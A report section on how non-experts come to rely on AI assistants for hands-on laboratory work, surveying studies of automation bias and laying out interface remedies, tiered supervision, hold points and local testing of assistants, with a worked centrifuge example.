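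An assistant that speaks less avoids this, but the newcomer may take its silence to mean that she has done the step correctly. With the assumed 90% detection rate, silence would be fairly good evidence, because the chance of a mistake in a step that passed without a warning would be about 1 in 900, compared with 1 in 100 for any step. If the assistant detected only 30% of mistakes, the chance would be about 1 in 130, so she could infer almost nothing from its silence. The silence would be the same in both cases, and also if her sleeve had covered the camera. The tendency to rely on a machine in this way is part of automation bias.

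Changing how readily the assistant warns only exchanges one of these problems for the other. A better compromise is to treat hazards according to the harm they can do. The assistant could interrupt for anything that might injure someone or destroy the sample, even if most of those warnings turn out to be false, and leave an untidy label for a note at the end. A beginner can't judge which warnings are safe to turn off, so the threshold shouldn't be left to each scientist, even though some might want to choose it. The model shouldn't choose it either, because setting priorities was the most common weakness Zhou and colleagues found. Whoever maintains the protocol could instead mark the few steps that justify an interruption.

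The assistant can also show what it was able to check, so that the lack of a warning is less ambiguous. The equipment summary in Xu and Zhao's system can mark an item as present, absent or uncertain, and a display could do the same for each safety check. If the newcomer saw "Gloves: not visible" instead of a blank screen, she would know to look for herself. She would soon ignore that message too if it appeared at every step, so the display should show it only for checks that matter at that step.

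## Why might a non-expert follow wrong guidance?

Non-experts may follow wrong guidance because checking it usually takes knowledge they lack. Suppose a newcomer is about to put DNA into bacteria, and an AI assistant tells her to mix the tube on a vortex, a machine that shakes it hard. Bacteria prepared for this step are fragile, and hard shaking can kill many of them. A trained colleague would reject the advice at once, but the newcomer asked because she didn't know how to mix them, so she has nothing to compare the answer with.

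A non-expert can go wrong in three ways. Suppose the assistant tells her to vortex bacteria that the protocol says to "mix gently". She may not notice anything odd, because she has vortexed everything else that morning. In that case, more information would help. Or she may notice the conflict but assume the assistant knows better, in which case she needs a reason to act on her own doubt. She may also not know what to ask. For example, she may leave the bacteria on the bench while she labels her plates, not realizing that they should stay on ice until she needs them. Someone else then has to bring up temperature.

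### Automation bias and reasonable deference

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes for clinical work. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, for example by vortexing the tube in spite of the instruction to "mix gently". They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them, for example by leaving the bacteria to warm up.

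A newcomer with no information against the advice isn't biased in this sense, only uninformed, and urging her to think critically won't tell her that the bacteria are fragile. Deferring can even be reasonable. Suppose the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and she doubts 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. When she has a doubt, the probability that the assistant is wrong is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 25\%$$

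If a non-expert overruled the assistant whenever she had a doubt, she would reject good advice three times out of four. But a one-in-four chance of ruining the experiment justifies a minute's delay, so she should stop and check when she has a doubt. Whether she does depends partly on how much effort checking takes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more as an answer gets harder to verify.

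An assistant may also stop people from recognising that they don't know something. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment using quiz questions and a model that the researchers chose because it usually got them wrong. Without AI, people admitted to not knowing 44% of the time. With it, they did so 3% of the time, or 8% when the researchers offered money. Given this setup, the size of the effect probably won't carry over to laboratory work. Even a smaller effect would be worrying there, because beginners who don't realise they need help may not ask a colleague.

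### Evidence from medicine

Most of the controlled studies come from medicine. The one closest to the newcomer's position appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even with bad advice, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

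If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, explanations help laypeople on average whenever the AI is right more than 62% of the time ($21/(13+21)$). A current assistant would probably exceed that accuracy on routine laboratory questions. Its explanations could therefore improve the average result of a class of beginners while making each wrong answer more harmful. The study asked for single judgements about skin and involved no manual work, but its central finding should apply fairly well to laboratory work, because beginners there also lack the knowledge to test an explanation.

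Training in AI use doesn't seem to be enough protection against wrong guidance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who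 did may have been larger.

A useful assistant would make errors in far fewer than half of cases, but rare errors could be harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right. Later, when a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An AI laboratory assistant that has guided someone through ten good experiments has gained the same kind of credibility.

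In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then see an AI answer with citations, judge whether the citations supported it, and give a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

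These counts are small, and being persuaded may have influenced how the physicians judged the citations, rather than the reverse. Still, the finding complicates the advice to show the original line of the protocol next to the assistant's instruction. If the protocol says "3,000 × g" and the assistant says "3,000 rpm", a beginner could see the matching numbers and take the protocol line as confirmation. The display should therefore highlight the unit as well as the number, and mark any differences between the two versions.

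### Hands-on work

Less evidence comes from physical tasks. In *RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people made microwave scrambled eggs and a scented candle while an augmented-reality headset guided them. Each person did one task with a simple assistant that worked from the written instructions, and the other with a system that also kept an explicit map of the steps and what each depended on. The simple assistant repeatedly suggested that one participant add milk, although the mixture already contained it, and the participant eventually over-diluted the eggs.

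The participant may have noticed the mistake and deferred anyway, since a person who has just poured in the milk probably remembers doing so. The assistant was also unreliable, as the team's figures imply that only about 12 of its roughly 57 reports of a missing step were correct. Ye and colleagues saw participants leave decisions to the assistant in other cases too, especially in unfamiliar situations. The participants weren't handling cells, but the conditions were otherwise close to bench work, because their hands were busy, the procedure was unfamiliar and the camera sometimes missed what had happened. One clear example among 12 people shows that such deference occurs, but it isn't enough to estimate how often.

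In the master's thesis *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) gave 18 people faulty guidance in augmented reality and tracked their eye movements. Those who trusted the AI more followed bad guidance more often, checked less and performed worse. Trust fell after early errors and then levelled off. It isn't clear that trust caused the poor results, because people who found the tasks hard may have had more reason to rely on the AI.

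None of these studies isolated the effect of a voice or a camera. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listened to the conversation but gave its advice on a screen. In the kitchen study, one participant distrusted the spoken guidance and relied on the text. Still, a voice or a camera could make people more likely to follow wrong guidance. A user can't reread a spoken instruction to compare it with the protocol, and someone who knows that the assistant has a camera may assume that it has looked at her tube and found nothing wrong. Researchers could test both effects cheaply by giving people the same wrong instruction in text, in speech, and in speech that begins with "I can see your tube".

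### Over-reliance isn't inevitable

People don't follow AI blindly. Across all the cases in which physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were right and the AI was wrong, the physicians kept their own answer about 65% of the time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't change that rate, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The rate is low partly because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. When experts switched their judgement across the 25% threshold, they were wrong more often than right (38 times against 29).

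Some apparent deference is also coincidence. Cusacovich and colleagues had 13 physicians conduct 260 simulated consultations. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, because the cases were misleading. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The comparison is still useful because a beginner in a laboratory might make the same mistake as a model without seeing its advice, for example by assuming that an enzyme works at 37 °C.

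The Active Site trial is the best evidence that novices in a laboratory can become more sceptical of AI, since its AI group lost confidence in the models over about six weeks. But lower trust helps only if users can tell which answers to doubt. If 15 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong and a user ignores one in five at random, she will on average avoid 3 wrong answers and lose 17 good ones. Hong and colleagues measured what participants believed about the models, not how well they told good answers from bad. Rejc's eye-tracking results are a little more encouraging, because they suggest that people with less trust also look at the instructions more, which can help them catch errors.

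### Does guided work teach the skill?

A newcomer may follow correct guidance perfectly and learn very little. In *From Following to Understanding* (Zhang, Yan and Suzuki, 2025), 16 people made pour-over coffee and built a small electronic circuit by following instructions on an augmented-reality headset. Their trust in the instructions averaged 4.94 out of 5 for the coffee and 4.5 for the circuit, and 13 of the 16 described carrying out clear steps automatically. One participant zeroed the scale as instructed without realising that the scale was there to measure the water he poured.

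For one of the two tasks, the display also showed short questions that challenged an assumption, linked an action to its result, or asked what would happen if something changed. People scored 0.66 standard deviations higher on a quiz about that task, enough to move an average person to about the 75th percentile. They also seem to have completed 15 of 16 tasks successfully with the questions and 11 of 16 without, though that difference could be due to chance.

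The participants were poor judges of their own learning. Their ratings of how well they understood a task had no clear relation to their quiz scores, and in the circuit task those who saw the questions rated their understanding lower (3 out of 5 instead of 4). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a similar result from office work, where people who got fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. So if a student says she understands the procedure, a supervisor shouldn't take that as evidence that she does.

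Zhang and colleagues gave the quiz straight after the tasks and didn't ask anyone to repeat a task without the headset, so their study doesn't show whether people could later work unaided. The Active Site trial doesn't show this either, because its AI group kept its chatbots until the last day. In a direct test, one group of beginners would do a procedure five times with an assistant, and another group would do it five times with a colleague teaching them. A week later, both groups would do it from the written protocol alone. If the assistant's group did worse in this last run after doing equally well in the first five, the assistant would have helped them do good experiments without teaching them the skill.

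Some dependence on an assistant is harmless. Few scientists remember the formula for converting force to centrifuge speed, and they don't need to if they have a calculator. Dependence matters more for skills people need when the assistant fails, such as recognizing an unhealthy culture. Trained staff can lose these skills through disuse, which researchers call deskilling. Newcomers may never acquire them, and would then be no better at catching the assistant's mistakes in their second year than in their first week.

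### Remedies in the interface

A general warning about AI error is the simplest remedy, but it can't be the main protection. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the influence of biased AI advice on people's decisions. The physicians in Pakistan, however, still did much worse with flawed advice after 20 hours of training.

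A display can instead show how uncertain each answer is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, coloured according to the average rating of three models from different families. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Adding the benchmark accuracy and traffic light raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the drop caused by flawed advice in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models. The trial can't show which addition caused the improvement.

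A traffic-light rating suits beginners because they can act on it without understanding the answer it rates. It would probably work better for text than for video, because with video all three models would receive the same blurred frame and could make the same mistake. A green light on a wrong answer could reduce a beginner's caution as much as a citation that seems to support the answer.

*Trusting the Tool* reviews research in which asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance. In the skin study, both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. A beginner, though, often has no answer to commit to. She can't predict a centrifuge speed, but she can find it in the protocol and read out the number and unit before the assistant gives its own. For the bacteria, the assistant could ask, "What might happen if you shook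 this tube hard?" and use even a wrong guess to decide what to explain. It should ask such questions before the work starts or during a long incubation, because a question in the middle of a timed step could itself cause a mistake.

None of these studies tested comparison with a reference image, so it has less direct support. The best argument for it comes from a finding in *Trusting the Tool* that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Most people can compare two photographs. If the assistant says the cells have formed a pellet at the bottom of the tube, the newcomer can look at pictures of a tube with a good pellet and a tube without one, and decide for herself. The pictures should come from the laboratory's own equipment, and they can't help with anything invisible, such as whether a clear liquid is the right one.

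Another possible remedy is to show users which steps the assistant has marked as done, as Ye and colleagues' system did with its map of steps. That system correctly recognised 90% of completed actions, compared with 46% for the simple assistant. Someone who sees "milk: not added" after adding it can correct that specific error, which is much easier than arguing with an instruction. The same display could help with questions a beginner doesn't know to ask. In an earlier study by the team, people kept asking "Is this right?" and "Can I move on?" An assistant could answer by listing what must be true before the next step, including that the bacteria are still on ice.

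## What supervision does a non-expert need for routine procedures?

A non-expert who follows an AI assistant needs a competent person to approve the protocol beforehand, to check the few steps where a mistake would do lasting harm, and to be reachable during the rest. For work that could injure someone within seconds, that person should stand beside the non-expert. No trial has tested this arrangement, so the case for it rests on how researchers kept novices safe in the existing trials, on safety duties that already apply, and on the kinds of mistake assistants make.

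### What the trials did

In the Los Alamos pilot, observers watched the participants throughout, and an expert offered help when someone got stuck. A technician had already run the task with the same materials to confirm that it worked. For future trials, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a protocol that stays safe even when a novice makes the mistakes novices are likely to make. This would exclude a protocol that uses two harmless liquids that become dangerous when mixed, even if no step involves mixing them. The researchers also want observers to have a clear standard for when to intervene.

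Even with this help available, six of the ten participants failed on their first attempt. Five of them failed on the second day, when they had to pick a colony of bacteria, grow it to a set density and add a chemical that makes the bacteria produce the protein. The expert mostly waited for participants to say they were stuck, which can't catch mistakes that nobody has noticed.

In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues required online and in-person biosafety training, but staff gave no technical instruction. The team limited the possible harm by using safer materials, including human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens and a strain of bacteria that doesn't cause disease.

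Participants also had to pass a pipetting test before they could start most of the other tasks. They made 15 dilutions of a dye, and an instrument measured how accurate they were. Few people passed at first, so on the second day the team raised the permitted error from 5% to 10%. It also let anyone who hadn't passed by the tenth day move on. That was reasonable in an experiment with low-risk materials, but a laboratory that uses such a test to decide who may work alone shouldn't waive it after a set time.

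Neither trial shows that an assistant can replace a supervisor, because neither compared the two. At Los Alamos someone was always watching, and at Active Site the choice of materials removed much of the need for a supervisor.

### Safety duties that already apply

In the United States, the main rule for chemical work is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, or the Laboratory Standard. Employers whose staff use hazardous chemicals must write and carry out a chemical hygiene plan. According to the text on FindLaw, the plan must include safe operating procedures, name the people responsible, and state which operations need prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee. Employers must train people when they first work around hazardous chemicals, and again before assignments that involve new kinds of exposure.

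If a newcomer follows an assistant's advice to replace one cleaning solvent with another, the new solvent may expose her to a different hazard, in which case her employer would have to train her before she used it. The assistant's explanation is unlikely to count as that training. Since the employer decides which operations need prior approval, a laboratory could require everyone to ask before departing from the written protocol on an assistant's advice.

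The Laboratory Standard protects employees, so it may not cover an unpaid student, and it deals with chemicals rather than bacteria or spinning rotors. British law is broader. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers, so far as is reasonably practicable, to provide the information, instruction, training and supervision employees need to stay safe. The Act also protects other people whom the work could harm, such as students. The UK's hazardous substances regulations (COSHH) cover biological agents as well as chemicals and require a risk assessment before the work starts.

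Many countries have based their codes for biological work on the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an incident is and how severe the harm would be, both of which depend on the organism, the procedure, the equipment and the staff's competence. The manual cites a review in which human factors, rather than failures of built-in protective equipment, caused most of the recent laboratory infections. A risk assessment for AI-guided work should therefore rate the newcomer's competence without the assistant, because the assistant could fail partway through the procedure.

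Some laboratories also have to follow rules on electronic records. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 applies to those that the Food and Drug Administration requires, for example in testing medicines. The laboratory must validate the systems that produce these records and keep a time-stamped trail of changes that doesn't hide earlier entries. A cloud model that its developer can change without notice is hard to validate. The safest use in these laboratories is probably to have the assistant draft a note, which a person checks and signs in the validated system.

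Research institutions have started to publish AI policies, but few seem to cover instructions that an AI assistant gives at the bench. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, for example, tells staff in *AI Safety, Privacy and Best Practices* (2026) not to enter personal information into any AI tool. In *UKRIO's New AI Guide Is Essential Reading for Lab Managers*, Galusha recommends a guide from the UK Research Integrity Office as a starting point for a laboratory's own policy. That guide is about research integrity, so a laboratory would still need its own rules on who may follow an assistant's instructions, and for which work.

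### Who is responsible for AI advice?

If a newcomer follows a wrong instruction from an AI, her employer still has all of these duties, because nothing in the Laboratory Standard transfers them to the maker of a tool. The maker might still be liable for a defect, depending on the country and the contract. The Standard defines a chemical hygiene officer as an employee with suitable training or experience, so software can't fill the role.

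Berkeley Lab's *Generative AI Tools in Research* makes researchers responsible for their use of such tools. This is fair to a trained scientist, who can judge the advice. A newcomer often can't, and holding her responsible for the advice's accuracy would mostly give her a reason to hide mistakes. It is more reasonable to hold her responsible for following the approved protocol, stopping at the agreed points and honestly reporting what happened. Whoever allowed her to use the assistant for that task should be responsible for whether the assistant was good enough.

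Someone also has to take over when this person is away. The University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2026) has an appendix on research safety during faculty absences, which includes a plan for oversight by a proxy. A laboratory could similarly name a deputy for AI-guided work, and postpone any work that needs a check if neither person is available.

### Matching supervision to the work

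Galusha's *How Should You Use AI Chatbots in the Lab?* reports that participants at a 2025 meeting of laboratory managers discussed which uses of chatbots were safe, risky or hazardous. The scheme below applies a similar idea to hands-on work. It combines the evidence and duties described so far, but it is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Possible mistakes | Example | Supervision |
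|---|---|---|
| Harmless, easy to see and cheap to repeat | Practising pipetting with dyed water | Someone reviews the results later |
| Harmless, but could cost a day's work | Growing harmless bacteria overnight | A supervisor is on call and answers within minutes |
| Could hurt someone, damage equipment or spoil later work unseen, but a person can check first | First runs on a centrifuge, or making a buffer for the whole laboratory | Hold points at those steps, and a supervisor on call for the rest |
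| Could hurt someone within seconds | First use of a scalpel or liquid nitrogen | A trained person stands beside the user |
| Could cause severe harm or destroy something irreplaceable, or the work has no approved procedure | Organisms that cause serious disease, chemicals that ignite in air, equipment repairs | The assistant gives no guidance, and a trained person does or directs the work |

A hold point is a step that nobody may pass until a competent person has checked the work. Its main advantage over an on-call supervisor is that it doesn't depend on the newcomer noticing a problem. In the Los Alamos task, a good hold point would have been just before adding the chemical that starts protein production. The bacteria first had to reach a density reading between 0.6 and 1, so a supervisor could have checked a single number. The results don't show whether a wrong density caused any of the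 failures.

Each step should have its own grade, because a long protocol may have only one or two steps that need a check. Making a buffer, for example, is mostly harmless, but if the newcomer gets the pH wrong and puts the bottle on a shared shelf, her colleagues' experiments may fail for weeks before anyone suspects the buffer. The hold point belongs just before she shelves the bottle, when it takes someone only a minute to recheck the pH.

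If a mistake would only waste time, simple arithmetic can help decide where to put hold points. Let $p$ be the chance that the newcomer has made a mistake, $d$ the chance that the check catches it, $L$ the time lost otherwise and $c$ the time that the check costs everyone involved. The hold point saves time on average if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

A hold point saves about 22 minutes on average if the chance of a mistake is 5%, the check catches 90% of mistakes, and a mistake would waste eight hours of work. That is well worth a five-minute interruption. If the chance of a mistake is 1% and it would waste half an hour, the same check saves about 16 seconds and isn't worth the interruption. A laboratory shouldn't use this formula when a mistake could injure someone.

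How well the assistant performs in local tests should also affect the grade, but only up to a point. Good results might justify moving harmless work from on-call supervision to later review. They shouldn't remove a hold point that protects people, because a laboratory can't run enough tests to rule out a rare failure. If an assistant makes no mistakes in 60 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 5%, since

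$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$$

It would take about 3,000 tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If nobody has tested the assistant on a task, the supervisor should treat it as if it were one row further down the table.

Supervision can decrease as the newcomer becomes more competent. After three runs in which she found nothing to correct, a supervisor might remove a hold point that protects only the experiment. The newcomer should do at least one of those runs from the written protocol alone. A measured result, such as the result of Active Site's dye test, is better evidence of competence than the supervisor's impression.

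### Work the assistant shouldn't guide

The last row of the table includes work where one wrong answer could do much more harm than even a good assistant would do good. One participant in *Beyond the Desk*, who makes fuel capsules for fusion experiments, said that if he has only ten chances to collect data and ruins one, he can't get it back. For data that important, he said, "people are much more comfortable trusting another person". A colleague can be wrong too, but usually knows the history of the experiment and can say when they aren't sure.

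Supervision should also cover emergencies. If a chemical splashes into someone's eye, they need to rinse it at once and call for help, without waiting for an AI assistant to interpret the scene. The laboratory should post its emergency instructions on the wall and practise them.

The Laboratory Standard requires employers to assume that a laboratory by-product of unknown composition is hazardous. A newcomer who has combined the wrong liquids should therefore step back and call her supervisor rather than ask a chatbot what she has made. Its answer would be a guess based on a photograph and her account of which bottles she used.

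The assistant also shouldn't approve protocol changes or help anyone get around a safety lock. It can still run a timer or take notes during work in any row, as long as this doesn't distract the people doing the work.

### Example: a centrifuge run

A newcomer needs to spin two tubes of a harmless strain of bacteria at 3,000 × g for ten minutes. She has never used this centrifuge, and its panel shows revolutions per minute. Her supervisor has already done the conversion for this rotor and written both settings in the approved protocol, so the assistant doesn't need to calculate anything. The run then goes as follows:

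1. She opens the current version of the protocol, and the assistant answers only from that.
2. She scans the identification label on the centrifuge, so that the assistant doesn't have to recognise the machine by its appearance.
3. She reads the model number on the rotor and compares it with the protocol. She then enters 5,790 and checks that the panel says "rpm".
4. She weighs the two tubes, adjusts them until they match and puts them directly opposite each other.
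5. She stops at the hold point. The supervisor checks the rotor, its lid, the tubes and the setting before the newcomer presses start.
6. She stays beside the centrifuge until it reaches full speed. If it shakes, makes an unusual noise or shows an alarm, she presses stop, keeps the lid closed and calls the supervisor.
7. Afterwards she compares the tubes with a photograph of a good pellet, and keeps the liquid until the supervisor has seen the result.
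8. She records the protocol version, the settings, the assistant's advice and anything she did differently.

Balancing matters because the centrifuge magnifies any difference in weight. At 3,000 × g, a difference of 1 gram pulls on one side of the rotor as hard as a 3 kg weight. Two tubes filled to the same level can still differ in weight if they hold different liquids, so she can't rely on a camera to compare them.

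Each check catches some of the failures described earlier and misses others.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved protocol | A typical speed that the assistant guessed | A mistake in the protocol itself |
| Label on the centrifuge | Instructions for a similar machine, or for a red button that doesn't exist | A rotor that somebody has changed |
| Rotor, number and unit | A wrong radius, or rpm confused with × g | A conversion that the supervisor got wrong |
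| Weighing | A difference that the camera can't detect | Matching tubes in the wrong positions |
| Hold point | Misplaced tubes, a loose lid or a wrong setting | The wrong sample in a correctly labelled tube |
| Stop conditions | An imbalance that everyone overlooked | A speed that is too low, which sounds normal |
| Pellet and saved liquid | A spin that was too weak | Cells that the spin damaged but still collected |
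| Record | The cause of a failure, after the run | Anything that nobody noticed or wrote down |

Keeping the liquid takes no extra work and is one of the most useful checks. If the spin was too weak, many of the bacteria are still in the liquid, and she can spin it again as long as she hasn't poured it away.

At the hold point, the supervisor should compare the panel with the printed protocol, not with the assistant's display. If the assistant catches 70 of 100 runs with a wrong setting, a supervisor who independently catches 90% of the remaining 30 leaves 3 mistakes. A supervisor who only confirms that the panel matches the display could miss all 30, because the display may show the same wrong number. Automation bias can affect supervisors too, especially busy ones.

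After a few runs without corrections, the supervisor can let the newcomer start this rotor at this setting on her own. The supervisor should bring back the hold point if the newcomer changes to another rotor or a higher speed.

### Testing the assistant locally

Before a newcomer relies on an assistant, staff should test it on the laboratory's own instruments with planted errors. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that future trials use mislabelled samples or incomplete reagents to create problems that are hard to diagnose. In a similar test with the centrifuge, staff could give the assistant an old version of the protocol, swap the rotor or enter the right number with the wrong unit. They should use tubes of water and never start the machine in an unsafe state.

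The tests should also include many correct runs, so that staff can count false alarms, and newcomers should ask some of the questions. Staff should record the number and type of mistakes at each step, because an assistant can score well overall and still do badly at the one step that could hurt someone.

A supervisor could also have the assistant give a wrong speed during a practice run to test whether the newcomer checks it against the protocol. The supervisor should tell her in advance that some practice runs will contain errors, and explain each one afterwards. Otherwise, she could learn to distrust her supervisor instead of the assistant.

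### Near misses, updates and failures

A near miss is a mistake caught before it does harm, such as a wrong speed that the supervisor noticed at the hold point. Under the WHO manual, staff should report incidents and accidents promptly and follow up with an investigation and corrections. Handling near misses the same way would show the laboratory where its assistant goes wrong in ordinary use. A report needs only the question, the answer, what was in the camera's view and how someone noticed the mistake, and it can leave out who made it.

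An assistant may be making mistakes even if nobody reports any. If it gives wrong advice in 2% of runs and the laboratory does 300 runs in six months, the laboratory should expect about six cases. The chance of having none is about 0.2% ($0.98^{300}$). If there are no reports in that time, people probably aren't noticing the mistakes or don't want to report them, unless the assistant is much better than the tests suggested.

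Laboratories also need to retest AI assistants after updates. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that even a change to the user interface could alter how much an AI system helps people, but that repeating a full laboratory study for every release isn't practical. They propose using large studies to find where AI helps, then turning those situations into video, text and audio tests for later systems. A laboratory can do this on a small scale by saving its planted-error recordings and questions and reusing them after an update.

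Using the same recordings before and after an update makes a decline easier to detect. Suppose an assistant judged 36 of 40 clips correctly before an update and 30 afterwards, with seven clips getting worse and one getting better. If the update made no real difference, at least seven of the eight changes would be for the worse only about 3.5% of the time ($9/256$). After such a decline, the laboratory should return to closer supervision until it understands what changed. It should do the same after a single new failure on a clip that involves a risk of injury, whatever the total. Where the developer allows it, the laboratory should also keep using the version it tested and choose when to update.

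The assistant will sometimes fail during a procedure, perhaps because the network goes down or the smart glasses run out of battery. The newcomer should have the printed protocol beside her and know whom to call. The protocol should mark where she can safely pause and for how long, for example "tubes can stay on ice for 30 minutes here". Staff can test this fallback by switching off the assistant during a practice run.

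### Does supervision cancel the time saved?

This supervision takes time, which is a reasonable objection to using an assistant, but many of the checks would be necessary without one. A newcomer who learned to use the centrifuge from a colleague would still need to balance the tubes and have someone look at her first run. The extra work comes mostly from testing the assistant, maintaining its protocols and dealing with its false alarms.

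Whether the assistant is worthwhile depends largely on how many people use it. Suppose each newcomer does a three-hour procedure ten times. Without an assistant, a colleague might stay for the first three runs and spend 15 minutes on each of the other seven, or 10.75 hours in total. With an assistant, the colleague might stay for one run and spend 25 minutes on hold points and questions in each of the other nine, or 6.75 hours. That saves four hours per newcomer. If the initial testing takes eight hours, and four updates a year take two hours each, the laboratory breaks even in the first year with four newcomers. It saves 24 hours with ten newcomers and loses 12 with one.

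No trial has tested the most important assumption here, that the assistant lets the colleague leave after one run instead of three. The evidence on time is mixed. In the Active Site trial, people with AI succeeded at cell culture sooner, but neither group had a supervisor. Users at Los Alamos complained that o1's answers were often too detailed and that sorting through them slowed the work.

A laboratory can test the assumption by recording how many minutes its supervisors spend on the first few newcomers who use the assistant and the first few who don't. If the assistant saves no time and the newcomers' results are no better, the laboratory should go back to a colleague and a printed protocol.
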